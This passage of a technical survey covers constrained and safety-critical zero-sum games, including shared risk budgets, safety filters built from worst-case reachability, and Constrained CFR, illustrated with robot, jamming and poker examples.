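| Quadratic for one player, linear for the other | Shared; permitted pairs form a convex set | Approximate local equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Bernasconi and colleagues |
| Neither convex nor concave | No coupling | Local equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Bernasconi and Castiglioni |
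| Strongly convex-strongly concave | Linear coupling that binds the follower | Leader's best commitment | NP-hard | Tsaknakis and colleagues |
| Any | Shared; convex only in each player's strategy separately | Any permitted pair | NP-hard | Jordan and Kamgarpour |

A matrix game with one shared linear budget belongs in the first row, so finding some equilibrium is easy. It can become hard when the players have different constraints. The hardness proof for bilinear payoffs uses a constraint that forces one player's strategy, y, to equal the other's, x. The payoff is linear in x and y separately, but when y equals x it can encode the equilibrium conditions of a hard game among many players.

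The leader's problem is hard for a related reason. Tsaknakis and colleagues give the example of the payoff x² − xy/2 − 4y² with the constraint x = 2y. The payoff is convex in x and concave in y, but substituting y = x/2 leaves the leader minimising −x²/4, which is concave. Minimising a concave function is trivial in this example because there is only one variable, but it is NP-hard with many.

The fourth row is relevant to neural networks because payoffs are generally neither convex nor concave in a network's weights. Removing the coupling would therefore not make local equilibria easy to find in the worst case.

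### An algorithm for a shared budget

In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) give what they believe is the first provably efficient learning algorithm for constrained Markov games. Each player has its own set of states, and neither player's actions affect the other's transitions. The payoff at each step can depend on both players' states and actions, and it can change arbitrarily between episodes. Each player's safety cost depends only on that player's own state and action, but the sum of the two players' expected costs over an episode must stay within a budget b. The players do not know the transition probabilities in advance, and they see each episode's payoffs and costs only after it ends.

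This is a many-step version of the limit x + y ≤ 1. It cannot represent a ban on collisions, because a collision depends on both robots' positions together, not on a sum of two separate terms.

The algorithm describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the frequency of each state and action under that policy, which the linear programs for Markov games also use. Dividing the frequency of an action in a state by the total frequency of that state recovers the policy. Because neither player affects the other's states, each controls its own frequencies, and the game has the same form as a matrix game with one linear constraint across both players.

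An ordinary Lagrangian would add a single penalty for going over budget. That fails here because one player minimises the payoff and the other maximises it, so any term that charges one player for an overrun rewards the other. Ding and colleagues include the penalty twice, with opposite signs. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two occupancy measures, r(q₁, q₂) the payoff, and g(q₁) and h(q₂) the expected costs. Primes mark the players' current strategies, which the formula treats as fixed:

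r(q₁, q₂) + λ[g(q₁) + h(q₂′) − b] − λ[g(q₁′) + h(q₂) − b]

The minimiser controls q₁ and can affect only the first penalty, while the maximiser controls q₂ and can affect only the second. Both now lose by using more of the budget. This assumes, as Ding and colleagues explicitly state, that the players compete for payoff but both sacrifice some of it to satisfy the constraint.

In each episode, the minimiser chooses the q₁ that minimises

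V·r(q₁, q₂′) + λ·g(q₁) + D(q₁, q₁′)/η

where q₂′ is now the maximiser's strategy from the previous episode and q₁′ is the minimiser's own, mixed with a little uniform randomness. D is a divergence that discourages large changes, which makes this a mirror-descent step. V sets the weight on the payoff and η the learning rate. The maximiser takes the corresponding step in the other direction. Each player considers every occupancy measure consistent with a confidence region around the transitions observed so far, which encourages exploration. The multiplier then moves by the size of the overrun:

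λ ← max(λ + g(q₁) + h(q₂) − b, 0)

Ding and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and total violation over T episodes are both at most of the order of

(|X| + |Y|) · L · √(T(|A| + |B|))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states, |A| and |B| the numbers of actions, and L is the number of steps per episode. The proof assumes only that some pair of policies satisfies the budget with slack, which is weaker than the Slater condition for Markov games and holds in the x − y game.

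The violation bound contains √T because the algorithm sets V to L√T and λ grows only as overruns accumulate. The penalty therefore cannot outweigh the payoff until the accumulated overrun is of order √T.

Average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee can take many episodes to become informative. Suppose each player has 100 states and 5 actions, and an episode lasts 10 steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average violation is about 6,300/√T. Total cost in an episode cannot exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 100,000 episodes. It falls to 0.1 after about 4 billion episodes. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

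### What the guarantee allows

The violation measure adds up overruns and underruns and counts a negative total as zero, so cautious episodes cancel reckless ones. Suppose that in the x − y game both players take the maximum risk in odd rounds and none in even rounds. They exceed the limit by 100 per cent in half of all rounds, but their measured violation is zero after any even number of rounds.

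Their regret is zero too. Ding and colleagues measure regret by pairing each player's actual strategy with the opponent's strategy at a fixed equilibrium (x\*, y\*). In this game the regret for a round is

(x\* − y) − (x − y\*) = 1 − (x + y)

because x\* + y\* = 1 at every equilibrium. Regret and violation together check that the players use about the whole budget on average. Neither reveals who used it.

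The players' starting probabilities of taking the risk determine how they split the risk budget. A unit of risk brings both players the same benefit and the same penalty λ, so the algorithm updates both players identically. If their probabilities start equal, they stay equal, and each player uses half the budget on average. If one player starts with a larger share, it keeps a larger share.

The theorem also requires the safety costs to come from a fixed distribution. In 2009 Shie Mannor and colleagues proved that when constraints can change adversarially, a learner cannot always keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) traces the later work, which avoids this result by weakening the benchmark. That work compares the learner only with fixed strategies that satisfy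 the constraint in every round, not just over the long run.

A coupled constraint can change adversarially even if the costs are fixed, because player 1's limit in each round is 1 − y and player 2 chooses y. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by using one algorithm to update both players, with a multiplier that responds to their combined use of the budget. Against an independent opponent, the weaker benchmark gives little protection. If player 2 uses the whole budget even once, the only fixed strategy for player 1 that satisfies every round's limit is x = 0, so a learner can match that benchmark by never taking any risk.

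Several papers from 2026 give stronger safety guarantees, but for a single learner with no opponent:

- *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does not let low costs at one step offset an excess at another. It still allows violations during exploration and limits their total size.
- *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. The learner has to start with a policy that is already safe with some margin, and it uses that policy to search for one with a larger margin.
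- *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) finds a limit to this approach. If the learner sees only noisy measurements of the constraint, and the noise distribution can vary, then regret and uncancelled violations cannot both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Extending the second result to a game would require a starting policy that is safe against every opponent, but when the players share a budget, the opponent may be able to make every policy unsafe.

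Research on several learners has made more progress by assuming little conflict between them. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) handles state-wise constraints by finding the states from which the agents can remain safe indefinitely and restricting their actions so that they stay there. The agents update one at a time and converge to a generalized Nash equilibrium. However, they all share the same reward, while an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to help keep a rival safe.

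Jordan and Kamgarpour also prove convergence. They use a barrier penalty that rises steeply near the limit, so learners who start within the limit stay within it. Their result applies to potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. A zero-sum game has that property only when the payoff splits into one term per player, as x − y does, so the result does not cover contests in which the best move depends on what the opponent does.

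### When only one side yields

The gap game is a version of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs in chicken normally include the crash. If each robot loses 10 points in a collision, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one robot always goes and the other always yields. In the third, each robot goes a tenth of the time, and they collide in 1 per cent of encounters. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both robots lose points when they collide.

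If only player 1 is penalized for collisions, two of these equilibria disappear. Player 2 always goes, because going gains a point when player 1 yields and avoids losing one when player 1 goes. Player 1 then always yields, because yielding loses 1 point and colliding loses 10.

A hard limit on collisions has almost the same effect when only player 1 respects it. The table uses a limit of 0.01 and the original payoffs, in which a collision scores 0.

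| Who shows restraint | Player 1 goes | Player 2 goes | Player 1's payoff | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Player 1 only | 1% | 100% | −0.99 | 1% |
| Both, with an equal split | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Both, each assuming the worst | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.01% |

Player 1 gives up 0.99 points per encounter when it alone respects the limit, but nothing under an equal split that achieves the same collision rate.

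If the robots cannot agree on a split, each can still guarantee staying within the limit by assuming that the other will always go. When both do this (last row), they collide a hundred times less often than the rule allows. But in 98 per cent of encounters both yield and neither gets through the gap, which does not count as a loss under the zero-sum payoff.

An opponent can also use up a shared limit on purpose. Tsaknakis and colleagues describe a radio network that caps the total power on each channel to protect other users. A jammer chooses its power first, and the legitimate user can use only what remains under the cap. The jammer can therefore hurt the user both by adding noise and by reducing the power the user is allowed. A jammer with enough power to fill a channel's cap can force a user who respects the cap to stop transmitting on that channel.

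A player that restrains itself unilaterally can lose more when its opponent knows about the restraint. If both robots lose 10 points in a collision, player 2 scores better by yielding whenever player 1 is more than 10 per cent likely to go. A cautious player 1 can still win some encounters if player 2 overestimates that probability. Player 2 can learn the true probability from a published safety rule, or by training against player 1 for long enough to see how rarely it goes.

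## What has been proved about safety filters in competitive games

The two robots at the gap could both respect a collision limit without agreement if each assumed the other would always go. A safety filter can apply the same worst-case assumption to every action in a match and replace any action that would let an opponent force a violation.

With perfect filters, self-play still works, and an equilibrium player does as well as any safe player can against safe opponents. That player can still do much worse than the best unconstrained player, by an amount that depends on the game.

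### Building a filter from a worst-case game

The designer starts with a safety margin, a number g(s) that is negative when the robot has failed in state s. For a robot that must stay on a field, the margin could be its distance from the boundary. A robot can have a positive margin and still be unsafe. If it is running toward the boundary at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop, so at 0.3 metres from the boundary braking can no longer keep it on the field.

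An opponent makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the robot is running towards a rival who can advance at 1 metre per second. The robot takes half a second to stop and travels half a metre in that time, while the rival can cover another half metre. The robot therefore needs a gap of 1 metre, twice what it would need if the rival stood still.

To find such limits in general, the designer solves a second zero-sum game in which only safety counts. The robot tries to keep the lowest margin it will ever reach as high as possible, and an imaginary opponent tries to push it as low as possible. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, analyse this game when the players' actions fully determine the next state. Its value V satisfies

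V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of (min over b of V(s′)) }

where a is the robot's action, b is the opponent's and s′ is the next state. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the maximal robust invariant set, or safe set for short. It is the largest set of states in which the robot can stay forever whatever the opponent does. An action is safe if it keeps the robot in this set against every possible b.

In a small game, a designer can find the safe set by elimination. The designer lists the failure states, then adds any state where, whatever the robot does, the opponent has a reply that could lead to a state already on the list. The designer repeats this until the list stops growing, and the states not on the list are the safe set. Randomising the robot's actions does not enlarge this set, because avoiding failure with certainty requires every action the robot might pick to be safe by itself.

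A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a simple design that runs the robot's normal controller while V is positive and switches to the safest available control when V reaches zero.

### The theorem for a single robot

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot with no opponent that trains with a perfect filter always on. The paper proves that the robot never leaves the safe set, even during training, and that learning algorithms with convergence guarantees on ordinary problems keep those guarantees. It also proves that the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never risks a failure.

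The proof of the last claim compares two equations. In each, the value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. One equation maximises over safe actions only. The other maximises over all actions, but the filter turns each into a safe action before the robot carries it out. The filter doesn't change actions that are already safe, so the robot can still carry out every safe action. Both equations therefore maximise over the same set of outcomes, and discounting ensures that they have a single solution.

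The argument works whichever safe action the filter substitutes, because the robot learns what the filter will do and plans around it. The choice of safe action does matter when a designer adds a filter to a finished policy. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAITH* that a filter that picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one ignores the effect on long-run reward. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated parking with a wall across the car's preferred route. A filter that tracked only that route never got the car to a parking space in 50 trials. In the trial they illustrate, the car stopped near the wall.

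Oh and colleagues also prove that a robot outside the safe set has some chance of failing under any policy. A perfect filter therefore blocks only what the safety requirement already rules out, so any loss of reward comes from the requirement.

The theorem does not give the size of that loss, because it compares the filtered robot with the best safe policy. In the experiments, filtered robots matched or beat the final reward of robots trained without a filter on two driving tasks. But the unfiltered robots also had safety incentives. One method limited their violations, and the other ended the episode at the first violation, which cut off any further reward. Zhang and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using a simulated humanoid that had to walk while avoiding a protected region. With a learned filter, it stayed safe in 99.95 per cent of trials and kept 97 per cent of the reward it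 earned without one.

### Making a crash a loss

Wu and colleagues extend the theory to two players by defining a safety-critical Markov game, in which a safety violation means an immediate loss, as in the robot race. A collision violates both players' safety margins at once, and if both lost, the payoffs would no longer add to zero. Under the fault rule, exactly one player loses, so the game is an ordinary zero-sum Markov game and has a value.

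Scoring a collision as a draw would also keep the game zero-sum, but a robot about to lose could then avoid the loss by crashing on purpose. Counting the collision as a loss for the robot that was closing faster prevents this, but it lets a defender win by stepping slowly into the path of a running attacker that cannot stop.

The definitions also have a problem if taken literally. In the robot race, the coupled margin is the distance between the robots, so a collision counts as a failure for both, even though only one is to blame. A state is then safe only if the robot can avoid even a rival that is willing to lose by ramming it. In an idealised chase between equally fast runners on an enclosed field, the pursuer can always get within any chosen distance. No state would be safe, so a theorem about matches that start in the safe set would apply to no matches. Counting only the collisions for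 which the robot itself is to blame fixes this. A robot that can stop in time is then safe, because a stationary robot never closes faster than the one that hits it and so is not to blame.

### Why an equilibrium survives filtering

Wu and colleagues compare two versions of the game. In the filtered game, players may propose any action, and each robot carries out whatever its perfect filter returns. In the safe game there are no filters, but players may choose only safe actions. The theorem states that any equilibrium of the filtered game, run through the filters, is an equilibrium of the safe game. The proof is by contradiction:

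1. Take an equilibrium of the filtered game and look at the actions the robots carry out. They are all safe, so they form a pair of strategies in the safe game, with the same payoffs.
2. Suppose that player 1 could do better in the safe game by switching to another safe strategy while player 2 carries on as before.
3. Let player 1 propose that strategy in the filtered game. All its actions are safe, so the filter leaves them unchanged and player 1 makes the same gain.
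4. But nobody can gain by switching alone at an equilibrium, so no such strategy exists. The same argument applies to player 2.

Step 3 relies on the worst-case definition of a safe action, under which safety depends on the current state and not on what the opponent is about to do. This avoids the difficulties of a shared risk budget. The safe game has a single value, and two agents from separate training runs can play each other without breaking the rule.

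The filtered game also meets both conditions in the proof that self-play finds an equilibrium. The payoffs add to zero, and the actions each player can propose don't depend on what the other does. Existing self-play methods therefore apply without new theory, although they keep any weaknesses they already had.

Wu and colleagues call the resulting players non-exploitable, but this is relative to the value of the safe game. If a filter forbids Risky in the Risky/Careful game, the row player's exploitability is zero in the filtered game but 4/3 when measured against the original game's value.

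### A losing position late in a match

Counting a crash as a loss does not remove this gap. In the earlier example, the losing robot's risky line, a lunge, wins 40 per cent of the time and crashes the other 60 per cent. Suppose its safe line wins 5 per cent of the time.

A perfect filter forbids the risky line because it might lead to a crash. This lowers the robot's chance of winning by 35 percentage points, even though the robot is playing the best safe strategy, as the theorem guarantees. If one match in ten reaches such a position and the filter changes nothing else, the robot's overall win rate falls by 3.5 percentage points. A rival who knows about the filter could lower it further by steering play towards these positions.

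The filter is the strictest of a range of possible rules. If the designer allowed a 6 per cent chance of a crash in this position, the robot could take the risky line one time in ten and win 8.5 per cent of the time. Each percentage point of crash risk adds about 0.58 percentage points to its chance of winning, which is the shadow price of the safety rule here.

The designer could also make a crash worse than an ordinary loss. If a win scores 1, an ordinary loss −1 and a crash −C, the safe line has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 and the risky line has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6C. The robot therefore chooses the safe line once C exceeds about 2.17. But to keep the game zero-sum, the opponent must receive C when the robot crashes, so the opponent gains more from provoking a crash than from winning the race.

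### Opponents who take risks

A perfect filter keeps its robot safe against any opponent, because the safe set accounts for every action an opponent could take. The payoff guarantee, however, covers only opponents who also restrict themselves to safe actions.

In the gap game, two robots with perfect filters always yield, and neither can exploit the other. But an opponent without a filter can win a point in every encounter by going. Wu and colleagues included unfiltered robots among their test opponents, though testing against them gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

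Li and colleagues analyse the case in which only one player has to be safe. That player maximises its worst-case reward using only safe actions, while the adversary may take any action. The resulting value is a guaranteed minimum payoff for a safe player. It can be no higher than the value when both players are safe, because the adversary has more options. In the gap game, this value is −1.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, dual policy iteration, improves two policies together. The safety policy is for keeping the safety margin as high as possible against the worst adversary, and the states it can keep safe form the current estimate of the safe set. The task policy is for earning reward within that set. The algorithm computes it by solving the usual linear program for a matrix game at each state, with the probability of every unsafe action fixed at zero. Outside the set, where a violation may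 be unavoidable, the task policy is the same as the safety policy, to limit the damage. The estimated set grows as the safety policy improves. They prove that both policies converge to the best possible ones in games with finitely many states and actions and no randomness in how the state changes.

For larger problems, they replace these steps with neural networks, including one adversary that attacks safety and another that attacks reward. They tested the method on balancing a pole, driving a simulated car and making a two-legged figure walk. It stayed safe with no adversary and against each kind, while two earlier safe-learning methods stayed safe only without an adversary.

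These tests used the same adversaries that the new method had trained against. A new adversary trained to beat the finished policy would have been a harder test. The adversaries were also weaker than opponents in a contest would be. On the pole task, for example, the adversary's push could be at most half as strong as the player's. An equally powerful opponent would usually leave a smaller safe set, or perhaps none.

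### Imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues say that exact methods for computing the safe set become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. The robots in the race observe 62 such variables, so Wu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the safety value. Their filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one that is safe by the network's estimate, and switches to a learned fallback policy if the search fails.

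A learned filter can make mistakes that break the proof. If it allows an unsafe action, step 1 fails because the robots' strategies are no longer safe. If it blocks a safe action, step 3 fails because a player may have a better safe strategy that the filter rules out. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the single-robot theorem guarantees nothing about their learned filter. For games, Wu and colleagues list bounding exploitability with approximate filters and policies as an open question.

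Some work addresses each kind of mistake separately. Oh and colleagues built a filter that simulated 100 steps ahead and approved an action only if the car could still stop afterwards. It had no violations in training, while a filter that relied on the learned safety value alone had some. Stopping always works as a fallback for a car among fixed obstacles, but in a contest it works only if the rules do not blame a stationary player for being hit. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) addresses the other mistake by defining a measure of needless intervention, ε. A filter with ε = 0 intervenes only when no safe continuation exists.

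Jun and Joa bound the reward a single robot loses when a designer adds a filter to its policy. The bound depends on δ, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and unfiltered policies in any state, which measures how much the filter changes the robot's choices. With a discount factor γ, and with A as the most that any one action can change expected reward relative to the policy's usual behaviour, the loss is at most

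√2 · γ · A · √δ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which supports a tighter bound of √2 · A · √δ / (1 − γ), or about 14 in this case.

The tighter bound also holds in games. An opponent with a fixed strategy is part of the environment, so the bound applies against every possible opponent, as long as A is large enough to cover them all. The worst-case payoff therefore falls, and exploitability rises, by at most the bound.

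This result only partly answers the question Wu and colleagues leave open. It does not show whether the filter keeps the robot safe, and it is useful only when the filter makes small changes. If a policy chooses an unsafe action 99 per cent of the time, and the filter always substitutes the action the policy chooses the other 1 per cent of the time, δ is about 4.6 and the bound again exceeds 100. Because δ is the largest change in any state, one such state is enough to make the bound this large, even if the robot hardly ever visits it.

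### Learning which states are unsafe

So far, the designer has known which states count as failures and has had a simulator for finding the states that lead to them. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop both assumptions. Their learner finds out how dangerous a state is only by visiting it and receiving a noisy measurement, so it cannot avoid every violation at the start. The aim is to limit the total violation, which grows with every step spent above the safety threshold and is not reduced by cautious steps.

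An appendix extends their method to zero-sum Markov games. The learner at first treats every state as safe. It records which states have followed each combination of state, its own action and the opponent's action. Before each episode, it uses these records to identify the states that could lead to danger, using the same kind of elimination that finds the safe set. It then solves the estimated game, assigning a payoff of minus infinity to any action that some known reply makes unsafe. As in Li and colleagues' method, the opponent faces no restriction.

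Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total violation over T steps is at most of the order of

√(ST) + S²ABH²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, and H is the number of steps per episode. The payoff lost relative to the best safe strategy grows in proportion to √T. The benchmark avoids the impossibility result for constraints that an adversary can change, because the learner's safe actions depend only on what the opponent could do. What the opponent actually does has no effect on them.

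The first term of the bound comes from noise in the danger measurements. For a single learner, Xiong and colleagues prove that this term stops growing if every unsafe state is above the threshold by a clear amount, as a collision would be. The second term comes from surprises, which occur when a combination of actions leads to a state that the learner has never seen it lead to before. There can be at most S²ABH surprises, and each can spoil at most one episode of H steps.

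With 100 states, five actions per player and ten steps per episode, the second term is 25 million. An episode can add at most 10 to the total violation, so the guarantee is uninformative for the first 2.5 million episodes.

The bound also doesn't limit when the surprises happen. An action looks safe until the opponent first uses the reply that makes it dangerous, so an opponent can avoid that reply throughout training and save it for an important match.

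## Adding constraints to regret-minimising game solvers

A safety filter enforces rules that a player must never break. It cannot enforce a budget, such as a rule that a patrol robot may fail to return to base on at most one patrol in ten. Linear programs can enforce budgets, but they become slow as games grow, so researchers solve large games such as poker with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR can also handle a safety budget with a small change to one player's update.

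### How CFR works

CFR divides a game into information sets, each a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, one information set contains every deal in which the player holds the same hand and has seen the same bets. The regret-matching learner at each information set bases its tallies on each action's counterfactual value, which is the action's expected payoff weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it.

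According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error of the average strategies after T rounds of self-play is at most on the order of |I|·Δ·√|A|/√T, where |I| is the number of information sets, Δ is the range of payoffs and |A| is the number of actions.

The average has to account for how often each strategy reaches a decision. Suppose a player always reaches a second decision in one round and never plays Risky there. In the next round, the player never reaches that decision but would play Risky if it did. Averaging each decision separately gives a strategy that reaches the second decision half the time and plays Risky in half of those cases, so Risky occurs in a quarter of games even though it occurred in neither round. CFR avoids this by giving a round no weight at a decision that its strategy never reaches.

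Convexity also determines how a designer should write the constraint. The probability of a risky manoeuvre late in a game is a product of the probabilities of the player's earlier choices, and in the gap game, limiting such a product produced a non-convex set. The sequence form solves this problem by using the probability of each whole sequence of the player's own choices as the variable. Payoffs and expected costs are then linear in these variables, so a budget on expected cost leaves a convex set.

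### Constrained CFR

Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, add convex constraints on one player's sequence-form strategy. Each round of their algorithm, Constrained CFR, has four steps:

1. The opponent updates with ordinary CFR. The penalty depends only on the constrained player's strategy, so it does not affect the opponent's choice.
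2. The algorithm raises a constraint's multiplier λ in proportion to the current excess, or lowers it if there is slack. It keeps λ between 0 and a bound β.
3. The algorithm goes through the constrained player's information sets from the end of the game to the start. It calculates each action's counterfactual value, then subtracts λ times the rate at which that action adds to the constrained cost.
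4. The learners update their tallies with the reduced values and choose the next strategy by regret matching.

Because step 3 works backwards, a penalty on a late action also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it. The extra memory is proportional to the number of constraints.

In the Risky/Careful game with a cap of 1/6, suppose both players currently choose each action half the time, λ is 2 and the step size is 1. The excess is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, so λ rises to 2.33. Against this opponent, Risky earns 1 and Careful earns 0, so ordinary CFR would add 0.5 to Risky's tally and subtract 0.5 from Careful's. The penalty lowers Risky's value to 1 − 2.33 = −1.33 and the player's average to −0.67, so Risky's tally falls by 0.67 and Careful's rises by 0.67.

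The same structure, a Lagrangian and two regret minimisers, can enforce constraints unrelated to safety. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator that uses this structure recommends actions to the players, and the constraints require that no player gain by ignoring the recommendations.

### What the multiplier bound does

Davis and colleagues prove that Constrained CFR keeps CFR's 1/√T rate for both the constraint violation and the duality gap (counting only deviations that obey the constraint). The violation shrinks to zero if β exceeds the optimal multiplier, which is 4 in the capped game. If β is 3, the largest penalty the algorithm can put on an extra play of Risky is less than the player gains from it, so the player converges to playing Risky a third of the time, as if there were no cap.

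A designer who doesn't know the optimal multiplier can start with any bound β, run the algorithm, and check the average of λ. If the average is close to β, the bound is too low, and the designer doubles it and runs the algorithm again. In the capped game, this takes three doublings from β = 1.

Setting β very high from the start makes the guarantee on payoff worse. The table applies the theorem to the capped game.

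| β | Bound on violation | Bound on duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30/√T | 59/√T |
| 8 | 10/√T | 81/√T |
| 100 | 4/√T | 755/√T |

In a game with two actions per player and β = 8, the theorem guarantees a violation of at most 0.01 only after about a million rounds. Convergence is usually much faster in practice.

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves a faster rate for CFR without strategy constraints. In games with an equilibrium that reaches every decision point, a version of CFR has constant regret, so the average strategies' gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The theorem does not cover payoffs that change with a multiplier.

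Constrained CFR guarantees feasibility only for the average strategy, so cautious rounds can again offset reckless ones. This does no harm in a simulator, because the designer can store the average and deploy it as a single fixed strategy, but a physical robot that learned this way would carry out the reckless rounds while training.

### When the rules contradict each other

Constrained CFR still runs if no strategy can satisfy all the constraints. Capping the multipliers at β is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of β from the payoff for each unit of violation. If β is large, the algorithm therefore settles on a strategy with close to the smallest possible total violation and maximises payoff among such strategies.

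Suppose a designer caps both Risky and Careful at 0.4. The two probabilities must add to 1, so they exceed the caps by at least 0.2 in total, and any frequency of Risky from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the total at 0.2. Within that range, the player's guaranteed payoff is highest at 0.4, so the player respects the cap on Risky and exceeds the cap on Careful by 0.2. Davis and colleagues note that a designer who cares more about the largest single violation can bound the sum of the multipliers instead. The player would then choose each action half the time and exceed both caps by 0.1.

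A linear program would report that the rules conflict. Constrained CFR returns a strategy anyway, so the designer has to check the remaining violation.

Davis and colleagues encountered mild conflicts of this kind in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. They used constraints to describe an opponent's past behaviour, with confidence intervals for how often the opponent took each line of play. Because they built each interval separately, the intervals were usually slightly incompatible. Even so, with 99 per cent intervals, fewer than 100 observed games were enough, on average, for the method to earn more against that opponent than an equilibrium strategy did.

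### The transit game

Davis and colleagues tested a safety budget in the transit game, where an evader tries to cross a grid without meeting a patroller. The grid is 2w cells long and w wide, and the game lasts 2w + 4 steps. Each player sees only its own position and actions, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The evader gains 1 point for escaping but loses 1 point for each meeting and 0.02 points for each step before escaping. The patroller's score is the negative of the evader's.

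The patroller should also be back at its base when the game ends. Earlier researchers enforced this with a large penalty. Davis and colleagues instead set a maximum probability of failing to return, such as 0.1. Because a move fails a tenth of the time, a patroller who always leaves the last move home until the final step would reach that limit.

Davis and colleagues ran Constrained CFR for 100,000 iterations with w = 8 and a range of risk bounds, and compared the results with exact solutions from a linear program. Risk was always within 0.001 of the bound, and exploitability was within 0.001 of the exact solution's. The theorem guarantees much less. If its game-specific constant is about the square root of the number of information sets, which they say is typical, the theorem allows a gap after 100,000 iterations that is about as large as the whole range of payoffs.

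Davis and colleagues also plot exploitability against risk. The probability of failing to return is linear in the patroller's strategy, so, as in the capped matrix games, each equal tightening of the risk limit raises the patroller's exploitability by at least as much as the previous one. A designer can use the average multiplier to estimate the increase from the next small tightening without solving the game again.

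The speed comparison used the simplex method in CPLEX, a commercial solver, with the risk bound at 0.1:

| Grid width w | Values in a strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 6,000 | Constrained CFR can be much faster if slightly lower precision is acceptable |
| 8 | not stated | The linear program is clearly slower than Constrained CFR at a precision of 0.001 |
| 10 | about 25,000 | The linear program is more than ten times slower than high-precision Constrained CFR |

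Asking the linear program for less precision did not help, and actually made it slower.

### Keeping every strategy within the limits

Two other methods obey the constraint in every round. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) covers linear limits that apply separately at each information set. Its method finds the corners of the permitted set and treats each corner as an action. With a cap of 1/6 on Risky, the corners are "never play Risky" and "play Risky a sixth of the time". Every mixture of them obeys the cap, so the learner needs no multiplier.

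The method works well when there are few corners, because it keeps a tally for each corner and its regret bound grows with the square root of their number. Setting a minimum probability for every action adds no corners, but setting maximum probabilities can add many. If a decision has 20 actions, each capped at 0.1, there are 184,756 corners, one for each way of choosing ten actions to put at the cap.

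Farina and colleagues tested minimum probabilities in two versions of Leduc hold'em, using CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative tallies to zero. The constrained learners converged at almost the same rate as the unconstrained one until they reached the best strategy the limits allowed. Their exploitability in the original game then stopped falling, and the remaining exploitability was due to the constraint.

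The constraint also improved play at decisions that are never reached when both players follow an equilibrium strategy. Such a strategy can play badly there, and forcing each player to try every action corrects this. In the larger game, the worst regret at any single decision was about a hundred times smaller with a well-chosen minimum probability for each action than without one. Minimums between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. Imposing a minimum approximates a refinement of equilibrium called extensive-form perfect equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) studies convergence for this refinement, using the current strategy instead of the average.

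Separate limits at each decision are a poor substitute for an overall budget. Suppose a player faces ten decisions in a game, each with a risky option. Taking the risk gains 4 points at one decision and 1 point at each of the others, whatever the opponent does. With a budget of one risky action per game, the player uses it where the risk gains 4 points. If the designer instead limits the probability of taking the risk to 0.1 at each decision, the average number of risky actions is the same, but the player gains only 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 points on average.

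*Regret Circuits* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) presents a method that keeps every strategy within an overall budget. A regret circuit builds a learner for a complicated set of strategies by connecting learners for simpler sets. CFR is one such circuit. To add a constraint, the circuit takes the strategy the original learner produces, projects it onto the nearest permitted one and plays that. If the learner assigns Risky a probability of 1/2 and the cap is 1/6, the circuit plays Risky with probability 1/6.

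This resembles a safety filter that stays on during training. The circuit also adds a term to the learner's losses that penalises proposals outside the permitted set. When the circuit measures distance in the ordinary way, that term at most doubles the losses, so the regret guarantee still holds. But an overall budget links decisions throughout the game, so each projection may have to adjust the whole strategy at once, which Farina and colleagues warn can take a lot of computation.

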